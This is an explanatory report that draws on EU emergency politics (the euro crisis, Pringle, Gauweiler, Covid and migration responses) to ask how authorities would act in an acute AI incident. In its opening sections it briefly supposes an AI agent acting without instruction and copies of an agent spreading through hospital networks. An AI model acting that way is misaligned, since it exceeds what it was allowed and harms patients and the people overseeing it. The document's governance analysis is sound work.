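# How AI governance regimes would behave during an acute AI incident: evidence from EU emergency politics

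## What is an acute AI incident, and what is emergency politics?

An acute AI incident is a sudden failure of an artificial intelligence system that is causing harm or is about to, so authorities have to act before they have established the facts. The cause may be a technical fault, an attacker who misuses the system, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) doing something nobody told it to do. AI governance, meaning the laws, regulators and company commitments that cover these systems, consists mostly of rules for ordinary times, such as tests before release, documentation, and fines after an investigation. These rules only partly show how governments would behave in the first hours, days and weeks of an acute incident.

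The European Union (EU) is a useful case because it adopted a broad law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024 and has a long record of acting in emergencies for which its founding treaties gave it few tools. These emergencies include the debt crisis that began around 2010, the refugee arrivals of 2015, the Covid-19 pandemic and the energy shortage after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Political scientists call much of what European leaders did in those years "emergency politics".

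### What makes an incident acute

An acute AI incident is sudden and seriously harmful, and its extent is still unknown when officials have to decide what to do. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, is an example. While an intrusion is under way, officials cannot be sure how far it has gone, and waiting to find out may let it go further. A chatbot that goes offline for an afternoon also fails suddenly, but the harm is mostly inconvenience and the company can repair the fault by itself. A recruitment program that marks down women's applications for three years does serious harm, but a regulator has time to collect evidence and hear the company before deciding, and a few more weeks of care will probably improve the decision.

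Whether an incident is acute depends on the circumstances. An outage becomes acute if an ambulance service depends on the system, and a slow harm can suddenly become acute when someone discovers a flaw that attackers are about to exploit. *Migration, Crisisification, and the EU's (New) Approach* draws a similar distinction between emergencies and "creeping crises". For the years 1985 to 1998, it contrasts the flight of refugees from the former Yugoslavia with the cross-border crime that came with the removal of border checks.

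Under the AI Act, providers must report "serious incidents", which are AI-related events that lead to one of a list of harms, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure. These differ from acute AI incidents because they may come to light months later, when nothing urgent remains to be done, whereas an acute incident may not yet have hurt anyone.

European law offers no ready definition of a "crisis" or an "emergency". *EU Crises and Emergencies* (Bellenghi, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Maastricht University where lawyers and political scientists could not agree on what the terms mean. In one of the workshop's papers, Aline Bartenstein and Moniek de Jong argue that whether governments move quickly or hesitate depends on how early public agencies detect a problem and make sense of it, which is directly relevant to AI.

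### Three layers of response

Governments have three kinds of tools for dangerous events, which Cinnirella (2025) puts in order in *'Emergency Powers' of the European Union*. The first is risk regulation, the routine requirements and inspections that make an accident less likely. The second is crisis management, which ideally starts once a risk has come true, when officials open coordination centres and follow existing response plans. The third is emergency powers, which allow fast, time-limited measures that may depart from ordinary law. The case for using them arises when the situation is urgent and the existing crisis-management framework cannot cope.

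Suppose that copies of an AI agent are spreading through hospital networks. The safety tests that the developer ran before release were risk regulation. Crisis management begins when the developer reports the problem and national cybersecurity teams start sharing information. If the copies keep spreading and no ordinary law lets an official order a cloud company to disconnect its servers immediately, the government needs an emergency power to issue that order, or it has to improvise.

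At EU level the last step is harder to reach than in a single country. Cinnirella reads the treaties as making EU emergency powers subsidiary, meaning the Union steps in when a crisis exceeds what a member state can handle, usually because the effects are spilling over into its neighbours. In *Balkan-Import-Export*, the EU's highest court also limited the treaty's economic emergency clause to urgent circumstances in which no other legal basis would let the EU act in time.

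The layers overlap because legislators sometimes write an emergency regime in advance and leave it dormant. One example is the EU's framework for securing medical supplies in a health emergency, which lasts at most six months once activated unless it is prolonged through a specific procedure. *Internal Market Emergency* (Moberg) analyses a newer example, an "emergency mode" for the EU's single market. National ministers can jointly activate it, which gives EU bodies extra powers and narrows the exceptions that individual states may claim. Such regimes have a trigger, a condition that someone must find to be met before the powers exist. If no trigger has been written, leaders have to argue that the situation calls for emergency action.

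### Who decides in the EU

Seven bodies matter for what follows.

- The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and enforces them, and in an emergency it drafts the measures and then runs them.
- The Council consists of ministers from the 27 governments. It normally passes laws together with the Parliament, but most of the emergency clauses in the treaties give the decision to the Council alone.
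- The European Council, despite the similar name, is a separate body in which heads of state or government set the political direction; in Cinnirella's account it has become the place where the EU in effect declares an emergency.
- The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, shares in ordinary lawmaking, whereas under the emergency clauses the Council consults it, informs it or leaves it out.
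- The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro and is independent of their governments.
- The Court of Justice interprets EU law and can annul what the other bodies do, though in emergencies it has intervened only against a "manifest error" and leaves the choice of response to the Council.
- The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind that can perform many different tasks and that underlie today's chatbots and agents.

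Much depends on whether the Council votes by qualified majority or unanimity. Under qualified majority, a Commission proposal passes if it is supported by at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Under unanimity, any government can block a decision by voting against it. *Managing Crises, Sharing Power* (Hollander and van Loon, 2026) gives a recent example of why this matters. In December 2025 the EU froze Russian assets indefinitely under Article 122, the treaty article that lets the Council adopt urgent economic measures by qualified majority. Using Article 122 avoided national vetoes but also excluded the Parliament.

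Foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity, so it matters whether an incident is classed as a security matter. Hollander and van Loon show how this causes difficulty in the case of damaged infrastructure in the Baltic Sea. EU institutions have a substantial role if the damage was an accident, but sabotage is a security matter, which belongs mainly to the member states and NATO. Who is in charge therefore depends on intent, which is often the last thing investigators establish. An acute AI incident would probably raise the same problem more sharply, because in the first hours officials may be unable to tell a malfunctioning agent from one directed by a hostile state, and the two cases involve different decision-makers and voting rules.

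### Emergency politics and its four types

The standard definition of emergency politics comes from the political scientists Christian Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White. Their *Europe and the transnational politics of emergency* defines it as a mode of politics in which leaders depart from convention and justify this as a necessary response to an exceptional and urgent threat. *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, by Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), divides this into two parts, a practice of breaking with rules or established norms, supposedly for a time, and a way of defending it. Both must be present, so a government that quietly ignores a rule is not engaged in emergency politics, and neither is a minister who talks of extraordinary times while following the usual procedure. The norms can include individual rights, the separation of powers, parliamentary procedure and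 state sovereignty, and they need not be written down.

Emergency politics is thus broader than emergency powers. A government may invoke a clause written for emergencies, stretch a law meant for something else, or bypass the law entirely. All of these can fit the definition, though their consequences differ greatly. Germany's handling of Covid-19 is an example from the lawful end of the range. Astrid Séville, writing in the forum by Heupel and colleagues, notes that German restrictions were still based on the country's infection-protection act, and that courts reviewed them and sometimes struck them down. She concludes that it was wrong to speak of a "state of exception", in which the constitutional order itself is suspended. Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply in the same forum that Germany did suspend rights and democratic procedures, but mainly through legal steps set out in advance. They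 see this as a reason to ask whether international bodies should have such steps too.

A harder dispute is whether the facts of an emergency make a particular response necessary. Kreuder-Sonnen and White think that the response to a real threat can still be a choice about what to protect first. The pandemic gives them some support. White notes in *Emergency Europe after Covid-19* that countries facing the same virus reacted differently, and that those with relatively strong public services, such as South Korea and Germany, avoided the most extreme lockdowns in spring 2020. White also says that governments did not all have the same options, since some could borrow and prepare far more easily than others. Even so, a claim of necessity deserves checking, which may be difficult with AI because the developer could hold most of the evidence.

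Kreuder-Sonnen and White divide EU emergency politics into four types, according to who departs from the norm and whose norm it is. In the supranational type, bodies with authority above the states, such as the Commission or the ECB, exceed the limits that normally bind them. White's chapter in *EU Crisis Management* (2022), by Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmidt and colleagues, gives the Troika (the Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund) as the leading case. The three institutions attached conditions to loans and used them to reshape budgets and economic policies that the treaties reserve for each country. In the multilateral type, governments act together and create structures outside the EU, as they did with the euro rescue funds of the early 2010s.

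A state can also engage in unilateral emergency politics by departing from EU norms on its own, for instance by closing its borders inside the Schengen area, where people normally cross without checks. Governments did this in 2020 in response to the pandemic, and Chatham House's *Border controls in Europe undermine the Schengen Area and the EU itself* (2025) lists nine countries, including Germany and France, that had extended border checks over irregular migration. Emergency politics is domestic when a government departs from the norms of its own political system. Hungary's open-ended emergency decrees during the pandemic, which White mentions, fit that description.

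One crisis can pass through several types of emergency politics. In the Covid-19 crisis, governments first closed borders and imposed lockdowns separately. From mid-March 2020, the ECB expanded its powers and finance ministers negotiated joint loans in an informal group. Kreuder-Sonnen and White classify the Council as supranational when governments pool their authority under the ordinary legislative procedure, and as multilateral when they only bargain with one another.

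### Why the EU is an informative case

In most national emergencies, a central government can give orders. The EU has no such centre, and White's chapter in *EU Crisis Management* treats this as a cause of improvisation. Many bodies share power and work together by convention rather than firm rules, so little deters a large enough group of them from bending the framework once they agree on an aim. Sharing power also gives leaders a reason to meet informally in small groups, where the strong can pressure the reluctant. Authority over AI is similarly divided among national regulators, cybersecurity agencies, the AI Office, foreign governments and the companies themselves.

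The EU's formal emergency powers are narrow as well. Cinnirella examines five treaty articles covering sudden migration, economic distress, balance-of-payments trouble, terrorist attacks and disasters, and armed aggression. The non-economic ones have hardly been used. The Council has used the migration clause once, in 2015, and France invoked the mutual-defence clause after the Paris attacks that year. No state has invoked the solidarity clause, which could most plausibly cover an AI failure because it refers to a "man-made disaster". White observes in *Emergency Europe after Covid-19* that the EU either governs crises as matters of markets, money or the movement of people, or does not govern them at all. This pattern may extend to AI, since the AI Act rests largely on the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

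Scholars disagree about how far law governs EU emergency action. In *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2023) argues that European emergency rule is largely unregulated, and so explores a set of emergency rules written in advance. Cinnirella answers that the existing clauses already form a system, though an underused one. In a lecture that Bellenghi and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Bruno de Witte argued that the treaties contain no general emergency clause, but that scattered powers and flexible readings of ordinary articles have let the EU adapt within its legal order. These scholars disagree partly over whether stretching a clause's meaning counts as complying with it. The same question would arise if a regulator used a product-safety or cybersecurity law to stop a dangerous model.

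In *A democratic audit for Europe in times of emergency*, Fossum and Lord (2023) note that the failure of one American bank became a global financial problem over a weekend, and that the pandemic took only about 48 hours to spread between Europe's closely connected societies. When threats spread this quickly, each democracy depends on how the others respond. EU bodies constantly depend on the member states because they have no police or army to impose emergency measures. Cinnirella notes that enforcement ultimately relies on the states' acquiescence. A regulator facing an AI incident may similarly depend on a developer whose engineers understand the model, or on a foreign government with jurisdiction over the data centre.

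The comparison has limits, since the euro crisis lasted for years and its outcome depended on money that public authorities could supply, whereas an AI failure may be over in hours and involve machines that a private company controls. The crises that Europe had to handle within days, and the AI incidents of 2026, will test how much of the pattern holds despite these differences.

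## What did EU leaders do in the euro crisis when the treaties gave them no tool?

In the spring of 2010, investors stopped lending to the Greek government on terms it could afford, and soon began to doubt Ireland, Portugal and Spain as well. The sixteen countries that then used the euro shared a central bank, but each government borrowed in its own name. They had no common fund for emergency loans, and several treaty rules seemed to forbid creating one.

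### The legal gap

The best known of these rules is Article 125 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the no-bailout clause. It says that neither the Union nor a member state may "be liable for or assume the commitments" of another country's government. Lenders who expected no rescue would charge a careless government higher interest, which would push it to put its budget in order. Article 123 bars the ECB and the national central banks from giving governments credit or buying debt directly from them, but they may still buy the same bonds on the secondary market, from a bank or pension fund that already holds them.

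The EU could lend up to €50 billion to member states then outside the euro, such as Hungary, Latvia and Romania, but the treaty article on balance-of-payments aid excludes euro members. Greece had only Article 122, under which the Council may help a state whose difficulties come from "natural disasters or exceptional occurrences beyond its control", and its years of overborrowing did not fit that wording well.

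A treaty amendment could have closed the gap, but every government must agree to one and every country must then approve it under its own constitution. The previous revision, the Lisbon Treaty, had come into force only in December 2009, after eight years of negotiation and three lost referendums.

Europe had about eighteen months of warning before May 2010, but it still had no agreement about who would pay and who would be in charge. The Wall Street Journal's *Peligrosa division en el Eurocomite* describes a secret working group that a few European officials formed two months after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, to plan for a euro country that could not pay its debts. A year later, Greece was in trouble and the group still disagreed about when and how to rescue a member. It never resolved the disagreement.

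### The weekend of 7 to 10 May 2010

On 2 May the euro countries agreed to lend Greece €80 billion in separate loans from each government, and the IMF added €30 billion. Olli Rehn, then the EU commissioner for economic affairs, recalled in *The €750 billion weekend* that this calmed the markets for only a few days. That history is by the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the permanent rescue fund that later grew out of these events. The history relies on the memories of people who were proud of the result, but its sums and legal details match the official record.

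The leaders of the euro countries met in Brussels on Friday 7 May. Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the ECB, told them that several countries and the euro area itself were in a dramatic situation, and after some resistance they accepted this. In their statement, they cited "exceptional circumstances" and announced that the Commission would propose a stabilisation mechanism to an extraordinary meeting of finance ministers on Sunday (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2010). The ministers had to agree before the Asian stock markets opened on Monday morning, which was the middle of Sunday night in Brussels.

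The Commission learned of this task late on Friday. Benjamin Angel, a head of unit there, met with his director-general until about 1.30 that night, then wrote the first draft between two and six in the morning. Neither he nor Rehn knew how large a fund the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, had privately agreed to accept, and Rehn said they couldn't find out.

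By Sunday the Commission had a proposal to borrow up to about €60 billion on the markets with the EU budget as security, and much more with direct guarantees from member states. The finance ministers were already waiting across the street for the text, which none of them had seen. The German minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, fell ill on landing in Brussels, so his deputy stalled until the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, could fly in. Financial Mirror's *Euro Crisis* reports that President Barack Obama rang Merkel twice to press for a large package, and quotes a French diplomat who compared the atmosphere to "the end of the world".

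The ministers accepted the first part of the proposal but could not agree on the second. The Council's lawyers wanted to take it out of the EU framework and base it on an agreement between governments. Germany would not guarantee borrowing by the Commission and preferred loans from each state, but other countries did not want to repeat the complications of the Greek loans. Maarten Verwey, a Dutch finance official who chaired a task force of national experts, asked the Germans what troubled them. He found that they could accept guarantees but objected to the Commission controlling the money. Christine Lagarde, then the French finance minister, was watching the time because of the market openings in Sydney and Tokyo, and asked her colleagues to stay at least another half hour.

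After midnight Verwey suggested a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one limited task. Such companies are common in finance and quick to create. This one would expire after three years, and the Commission would not control it. Each state would guarantee only its own share of the company's bonds, which avoided the joint debt that Germany and others rejected. De Maizière agreed, and the ministers had a deal.

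| Part of the package | Sum | Legal form | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Financial Stabilisation Mechanism (EFSM) | up to €60 billion | EU regulation under Article 122, with the EU budget as security | Commission and Council |
| European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF) | up to €440 billion | Luxembourg company with guarantees from euro states | Euro-area governments |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | about €250 billion expected | Ordinary IMF loans, country by country | IMF |

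The €750 billion total was partly a matter of presentation. The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions of the (Ecofin) Council of 9 May 2010* (2010) says that ministers expected the IMF to provide "at least half as much" as the EU, which is the source of the €250 billion attributed to the IMF. The IMF never published that number. Thomas Wieser, a senior official in the negotiations, thought €200 billion would be enough for the governments' share, but he asked for €400 billion because he expected others to halve it. Nobody did. He then added €40 billion to bring the two European funds to a round €500 billion, a result he called "a mixture of arithmetic and accident".

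### A fund without a telephone number

The EFSF was an extra-treaty institution, a body that EU states create outside the EU treaties through a private company or a separate agreement. The finance ministers of the euro countries approved it on 7 June 2010, according to a chronology by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. They were meeting as the Eurogroup, which the treaties describe as informal and which cannot pass laws. In practice, the Eurogroup came to make the main decisions about rescue loans during the crisis, because its ministers controlled the national guarantees.

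Governments set up a €440 billion fund as a company in Luxembourg, where a notary read out the founding deed in a meeting room at the finance ministry. The ESM's *All eyes on Luxembourg* gives its starting capital as €31,000, which Luxembourg paid as the only shareholder for the first few weeks. Klaus Regling, the chief executive, began work on 1 July with "no office, no staff, no telephone number, no email address". Governments had considered using the European Investment Bank, which already had offices and staff, but the bank's members did not want it to take on more euro-area risk. The bank instead agreed to lend the fund staff and office space and to run its accounts and computers, while Germany's debt agency handled the borrowing.

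Because the EFSF was a private company, the finance ministry officials who became its directors risked being held personally liable if it failed to repay a bond. Italy insured its representative for about €2 billion. The EFSF sold its first bond, worth €5 billion, on 25 January 2011 to help pay for loans to Ireland, more than eight months after ministers announced the fund.

During those months the ECB was the only European body already able to intervene in the bond markets. On 6 May journalists asked Trichet whether it would consider buying government bonds, and on 10 May the ECB (2010) announced that it would buy them through the Securities Markets Programme. It bought on the secondary market and so kept to the wording of Article 123. It also presented the purchases as monetary policy, arguing that bond markets had become so "dysfunctional" that its interest-rate decisions no longer reached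 borrowers properly. To avoid adding to the money supply, it promised to withdraw from banks as much money as it paid out for bonds.

The announcement set no limit on the purchases. The ECB bought €16.5 billion of bonds in the first week, and at the peak in 2012 it held about €220 billion of Greek, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian debt. In the ESM's history of that weekend, Trichet spoke of "enormous resistance from the governments". He said the ECB had acted first because it could step in at once, while the governments still had to build a fund.

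### The permanent fund and its conditions

The EFSF was set up for three years, and by October 2010 the leaders wanted a permanent mechanism. Germany insisted on a treaty amendment to make this legally safe. The leaders chose a simplified procedure, which still required unanimity and national approval and was available only if the amendment gave the EU no new powers. They therefore added a short paragraph to Article 136 stating that euro countries "may establish a stability mechanism" if indispensable to the stability of the euro area, and that any aid must come with strict conditions. They also agreed to stop using Article 122 for such aid, but in July 2015 they used it again for a short-term loan of about €7 billion to Greece.

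The fund itself came from a separate treaty that the seventeen euro countries of the time signed on 2 February 2012. It gave the ESM an initial lending capacity of €500 billion. To avoid the delays of EU treaty change, its drafters let it take effect once countries holding 90% of the fund's capital had ratified it, so a small state could not hold up the rest. Germany's ratification met that threshold on 27 September 2012. Estonia, with less than 0.2% of the capital, completed its ratification a few days later. The amendment to Article 136 had no such rule, so it had to wait for the Czech Republic to ratify it the following spring. The amendment was supposed to secure the fund's legality, but it took effect on 1 May 2013, seven months after the fund's treaty.

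The ESM's board of governors consists of the same finance ministers as the Eurogroup. They normally need unanimity to grant a loan, although an abstention does not block one. The ESM treaty also allows an emergency vote with an 85% majority if the Commission and the ECB both conclude that failing to decide urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability. Votes are proportional to capital shares, so only Germany, France and Italy keep a veto in an emergency vote. The Commission and the ECB have no vote, and their role in triggering the procedure makes it harder for the large lenders to declare an emergency just to override a small lender.

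Governments that borrowed had to deal with the Troika of Commission, ECB and IMF. Under the ESM treaty, a country in trouble applies to the fund, and the Commission and the ECB assess whether the euro area is at risk, whether the country's debt is sustainable and how much it needs. Working with the ECB and, where possible, the IMF, the Commission then negotiates a memorandum of understanding, which lists the spending cuts and reforms the country must carry out in return for the money. The same three bodies check that the country complies. The ministers formally approve the loan and its conditions, but they work from the Troika's assessment, and a government that is running out of cash has little room to bargain. The EFSF's earlier loans to Ireland and Portugal worked in much the same way.

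Leaders used a separate treaty for budget discipline too. In December 2011 most of them wanted to write stricter deficit limits into the EU treaties, but David Cameron, the British prime minister, blocked the change because he did not get safeguards for Britain's financial industry. In March 2012, 25 of the 27 member states signed the Fiscal Compact instead, without Britain and the Czech Republic. Signatories must write a balanced-budget rule into national law, with a structural deficit (the deficit after allowing for the state of the economy) of no more than 0.5% of GDP for most countries. The compact needed ratification by only twelve euro countries to take effect, and from March 2013 a country had to have ratified it to receive an ESM loan. Cameron's veto thus had little effect on countries willing to act outside the EU framework.

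### Pringle: the fund goes to court

Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, challenged Ireland's ratification of the ESM treaty in April 2012. He argued that the euro countries were building a permanent institution to get around the EU treaties' prohibitions. Ireland's Supreme Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which used its accelerated procedure. The court rejected all his objections in *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland* (2012), decided on 27 November, two months after the fund was established.

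The Court first asked whether the fund, the ESM, was a matter of monetary policy, which belongs exclusively to the EU for euro countries. The treaties do not define monetary policy, so the Court looked at its main objective, which is stable prices. The ESM's objective was the financial stability of the euro area, and the Court held that any indirect effect on prices did not make it monetary policy. It was economic policy, where the EU mostly coordinates and the states keep their own powers. The treaties gave the EU no specific power to create a permanent fund. That gap had caused the trouble in 2010, but the Court reasoned that it left the states free to create the fund themselves.

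Article 123 was easier to deal with, because its ban on financing governments applies to central banks and the ESM is not one. The no-bailout clause, Article 125, was harder. The Court of Justice noted that it forbids a state to be liable for another's debts or to assume them, which is narrower than a ban on all help. If all help were forbidden, the Court reasoned, Article 122 would have had to be written as an exception. The Court then considered the clause's purpose, which is to keep governments under market pressure so that they budget soundly and the currency union stays stable. It found a loan compatible with that purpose if the borrower remains responsible for its existing debts and has to repay the loan. The aid must also be indispensable for the stability of the euro area as a whole and come with strict conditions, two requirements that European Law Blog's *To bail out or not to bail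 out* (2012) quotes in its summary of the case.

Neither requirement appears in the text of Article 125. The Court cited an ECB opinion for them, and they closely resemble the new paragraph of Article 136, which was not yet in force. The ruling thus gave legal force to what began as a demand by the lending countries. After *Pringle*, a generous loan without strict conditions would probably be unlawful.

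Two other parts of the judgment made it easier to use institutions outside the EU treaties. The states could give the Commission and the ECB tasks in the ESM, because neither made binding decisions of its own there and the tasks did not change their essential character. The states also did not have to wait for the amendment to Article 136, since it only confirmed a power they already had. The Court also held that the states were not implementing EU law when they set up the ESM, so the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights did not apply to that step.

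National judges were more demanding in one respect. In September 2012, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to ratify the ESM treaty only on condition that the country's liability could not rise above about €190 billion without the German representative's consent. The year before, the court had required the German parliament to have a say in EFSF guarantees.

### The 2012 promise and Gauweiler

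The new funds did not end the crisis. By the summer of 2012 Spain and Italy were paying interest rates that investors thought unsustainable, and together they were too large for the ESM to rescue. In July Mario Draghi, who had succeeded Trichet, promised that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September the ECB set out its plan for keeping this promise, Outright Monetary Transactions. The ECB could buy unlimited amounts of bonds issued by selected euro countries, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-62/14, Gauweiler* explains. A country would first have to accept an ESM programme and its conditions, and the ECB would mainly buy bonds with one to three years left to run.

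Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, and others argued that this was a disguised rescue of governments. The German constitutional court largely agreed and, for the first time, asked the Court of Justice for a ruling. The Court of Justice gave it in June 2015, in the *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2015).

As in *Pringle*, the judges classified the programme by its objective. The ECB wanted its interest-rate decisions to work in every euro country, and fear that the currency might break up was keeping them from doing so. That made the programme monetary policy, even if it also helped to stabilise the euro area. The judges allowed the ECB "broad discretion" in choosing its method (European Court of Justice, 2015, press release), because such programmes require technical choices and complex forecasts. They still checked whether the ECB had given reasons and whether the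 programme went further than necessary.

Article 123 was a greater obstacle here than in *Pringle* because it applies directly to the ECB. The Court allowed the ECB to buy bonds on the secondary market, unless doing so would have the same effect as buying them from the government. If banks were certain that the ECB would buy a new bond from them, they would in effect be intermediaries between the government and the ECB. The ECB therefore had to wait a minimum period after a bond was issued before buying it, and it could not announce in advance when or how much it would buy. *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme (2015)* also interprets the judgment as approval that depends on safeguards.

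Under the two rulings, buying a struggling country's bonds on the secondary market is economic policy when the ESM does it but monetary policy when the ECB does it, even though the ECB buys the same bonds from the same sellers, and only after the country has agreed on conditions with the ESM. The distinction seems a little too convenient, because it depends on stated objectives, which gives institutions a good deal of control over how their actions are classified. *Outright Monetary Transactions and the stability mandate of the ECB*, another commentary on the case, argues that it reflects a deeper change, in which the crisis forced a currency union built around stable prices to protect financial stability as well.

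### What the measures achieved

Four months after the weekend in Brussels, Institutional Investor's *Is the Euro Zone Back From the Brink* reported that fears of a default had eased and government bond markets were calmer. It credited the loans, the new fund and the ECB's purchases together. All three came within about ten days of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The calm did not last, and Ireland asked for help in November 2010 and Portugal in April 2011. On 6 May 2010 Trichet had said that default was "out of the question", but in March 2012 private holders of Greek bonds had to accept a loss of more than half the bonds' face value. The 2012 promise worked better. Borrowing costs for Spain and Italy fell without the ECB having to buy a single bond under the programme. Almost three years later, Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU rules OMT programme compatible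 with treaties* (2015) described the programme as "never implemented". Investors believed the ECB because it could create euros without limit.

Ireland left its programme in 2013 and Portugal in 2014. Greece left in 2018, after three rounds of loans. No country left the euro. But a commentary from Bard College argues that the ECB waited too long to act while credit became scarce and governments cut spending, and that domestic demand in the euro area shrank for eight consecutive quarters. The ECB promise that worked in 2012 might have prevented much of that if it had been made in 2010, although Draghi could point to a permanent fund and its conditions, which Trichet did not have.

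### Capacity first, legal form second, approval later

In May 2010 the ECB moved first because it had traders, money and the authority to use both. The governments had money but no way to lend it jointly, until they found a legal form in company law at about two in the morning. The treaty creating a permanent rescue fund took effect 28 months later, and the *Pringle* judgment came two months after that. The *Gauweiler* judgment came 33 months after the ECB had announced the programme at issue. In both cases, the judges knew that striking the measure down could restart the crisis.

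Law still shaped what the leaders did, and officials chose forms for both the rescue funds and the bond purchases that a court could accept. The ECB bought bonds only on the secondary market because of Article 123. The EFSF had an end date partly because the treaties offered no basis for a permanent fund. Loans came with conditions that lawyers could later defend.

In an AI incident, who is able to act is therefore at least as important as who is formally responsible. A regulator with the right to order a shutdown but without engineers, access to the developer's systems or a reliable way to contact the data centre would be in roughly Regling's position on 1 July 2010. The developer, a cloud company or an intelligence service could act sooner, and governments would then probably look for a legal basis for what it had already done. The EFSF had eight months to become useful, partly because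 the ECB could stabilise the markets in the meantime, but an AI failure that spreads within hours would leave no time to build a missing institution.

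## How did the EU act in crises that moved within days?

The euro rescue fund took eight months to become usable. In several later crises, European governments had only days or weeks to respond, and they usually acted separately before acting together. The table shows the number of days from the event that raised the alarm to an early national measure and to the first binding EU act.

| Crisis | Alarm | National measure | Binding EU act |
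|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, 2015 | 4 September: people stranded in Budapest start walking to Austria | Same night: Austria and Germany let them in | 10 days: relocation of 40,000 asylum seekers |
| Covid-19, 2020 | 21 February: doctors find an outbreak in Lombardy | 2 days: Italy seals off eleven towns | 23 days: export controls on protective equipment |
| Vaccine shortage, 2021 | 22 January: AstraZeneca cuts its planned deliveries | None of note | 7 days: export controls on vaccines |
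| Refugees from Ukraine, 2022 | 24 February: Russia invades | Same day: Poland opens reception points | 8 days: temporary protection |
| Gas shortage, 2022 | 14 June: Gazprom reduces flows to Germany | Within 6 days: Austria, Germany and the Netherlands turn back to coal | 52 days: gas-saving regulation |

The starting dates involve some judgment. The EU took 45 days if the count starts on 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the coronavirus. The ten-day figure for 2015 also understates the delay, because the Commission had proposed that relocation in May.

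### Masks, borders and vaccines

On 26 February 2020, Italy asked for masks through the EU's civil protection mechanism, a system for sharing emergency aid, but no other member state offered any. France requisitioned its masks on 3 March, and a day later Germany banned exports of protective equipment, even to other EU countries. Austria began checking travellers from Italy on 11 March, and within a week Czechia, Denmark, Poland and Germany had also closed their borders to most people. Lorries, some carrying goods that hospitals needed, queued for up to 60 kilometres on the German side of the Polish border.

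The Commission took the first binding EU measure under an ordinary trade regulation, which lets it restrict exports when essential goods run short. From 15 March, companies needed permission to send protective equipment out of the EU. This also dealt with the national bans, because governments no longer had to fear that traders in a neighbouring country would resell their masks overseas. Germany lifted its ban on sales within the EU a few days later. On 17 March, EU leaders agreed to close the external border to non-essential travel, and on 23 March the Commission asked governments to open "green lanes" where a lorry could cross in 15 minutes.

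A joint EU tender for gloves and gowns, launched on 28 February 2020, drew no suitable offers, and the Commission had to repeat it in March. In June, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands formed their own group to buy vaccines and reached a deal with AstraZeneca for up to 400 million doses. Smaller countries feared that they would get vaccines last, and within days the Commission took over the buying for all 27 member states. It paid the manufacturers' deposits from an emergency fund that the Council had created in 2016 to help Greece house refugees. The Council had approved the law creating that fund 13 days after the Commission proposed it.

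Common borrowing took longer. In April 2020, the Commission proposed SURE, a programme of up to €100 billion in loans to help governments pay the wages of workers idled by the lockdowns. The Council adopted it on 19 May, but lending could not start until every member state had signed a guarantee, which took until September. In July, after a four-day summit, the leaders agreed that the EU would borrow €750 billion for a recovery fund, Next Generation EU. The EU sold the first bonds in June 2021. *The emergency lane*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, describes governments "improvising" their way to unity after cooperation had broken down. It adds that by mid-2024 the EU had paid out less than half of the fund's grants and less than a quarter of its loans.

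The pandemic also produced the clearest example of the EU making a mistake in haste. On 22 January 2021, AstraZeneca told the Commission that it would deliver less than half the doses planned for the first quarter. The Commission came under pressure because Britain was vaccinating much faster, partly with AstraZeneca's vaccine. On Friday 29 January, the Commission announced that vaccine makers would need permission to export vaccines from the EU.

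The published text contained a clause about Northern Ireland. Under the Brexit agreement, goods could move freely from the Republic of Ireland into Northern Ireland, so a company could have sent vaccines to Britain by that route. To prevent this, the Commission invoked Article 16 of the agreement's Irish protocol, a safeguard for serious difficulties. The protocol had been in full operation for four weeks, and its purpose was to avoid controls at the Irish border, which many people feared would endanger the peace in Northern Ireland. Article 16 requires a party to notify the other side and normally to wait a month before acting, but the Commission had warned neither the Irish nor the British government. After calls from both prime ministers that evening, it dropped the clause before midnight.

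The export controls stayed in place, and no vaccine was ever stopped at the Irish border. But unionist politicians in Northern Ireland, who wanted to get rid of the protocol, could point out that the EU had been ready to set it aside within a month. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the Parliament in February that she deeply regretted the mistake. The officials had the legal authority to control exports, and they knew vaccines and trade well. But they missed a consequence in a field that others in the same building knew well, and they would probably have caught it if they had phoned Dublin.

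### Relocation and the EU-Turkey Statement

In September 2015, the Council used Article 78(3), the treaty's migration clause, to move asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece. On 14 September it agreed to relocate 40,000 people, and on 22 September another 120,000, this time by outvoting Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary and Slovakia sued and lost in 2017. The vote was legally binding but did little to secure compliance. Hungary took nobody, and governments had relocated only about 35,000 people by the time the scheme ended. Germany had already brought back checks on its Austrian border on 13 September, the day before the first decision.

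The leaders then turned to Turkey. On 7 March 2016, its prime minister surprised a summit in Brussels with a new offer, and eleven days later the two sides announced the EU-Turkey Statement. Turkey would take back everyone who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands from 20 March and did not qualify for asylum in Greece. For every Syrian Greece sent back, the EU would take in another Syrian directly from Turkey, up to 72,000. The EU also promised to speed up payment of €3 billion for refugees in Turkey and add up to €3 billion more, and it offered the prospect of visa-free travel for Turkish citizens.

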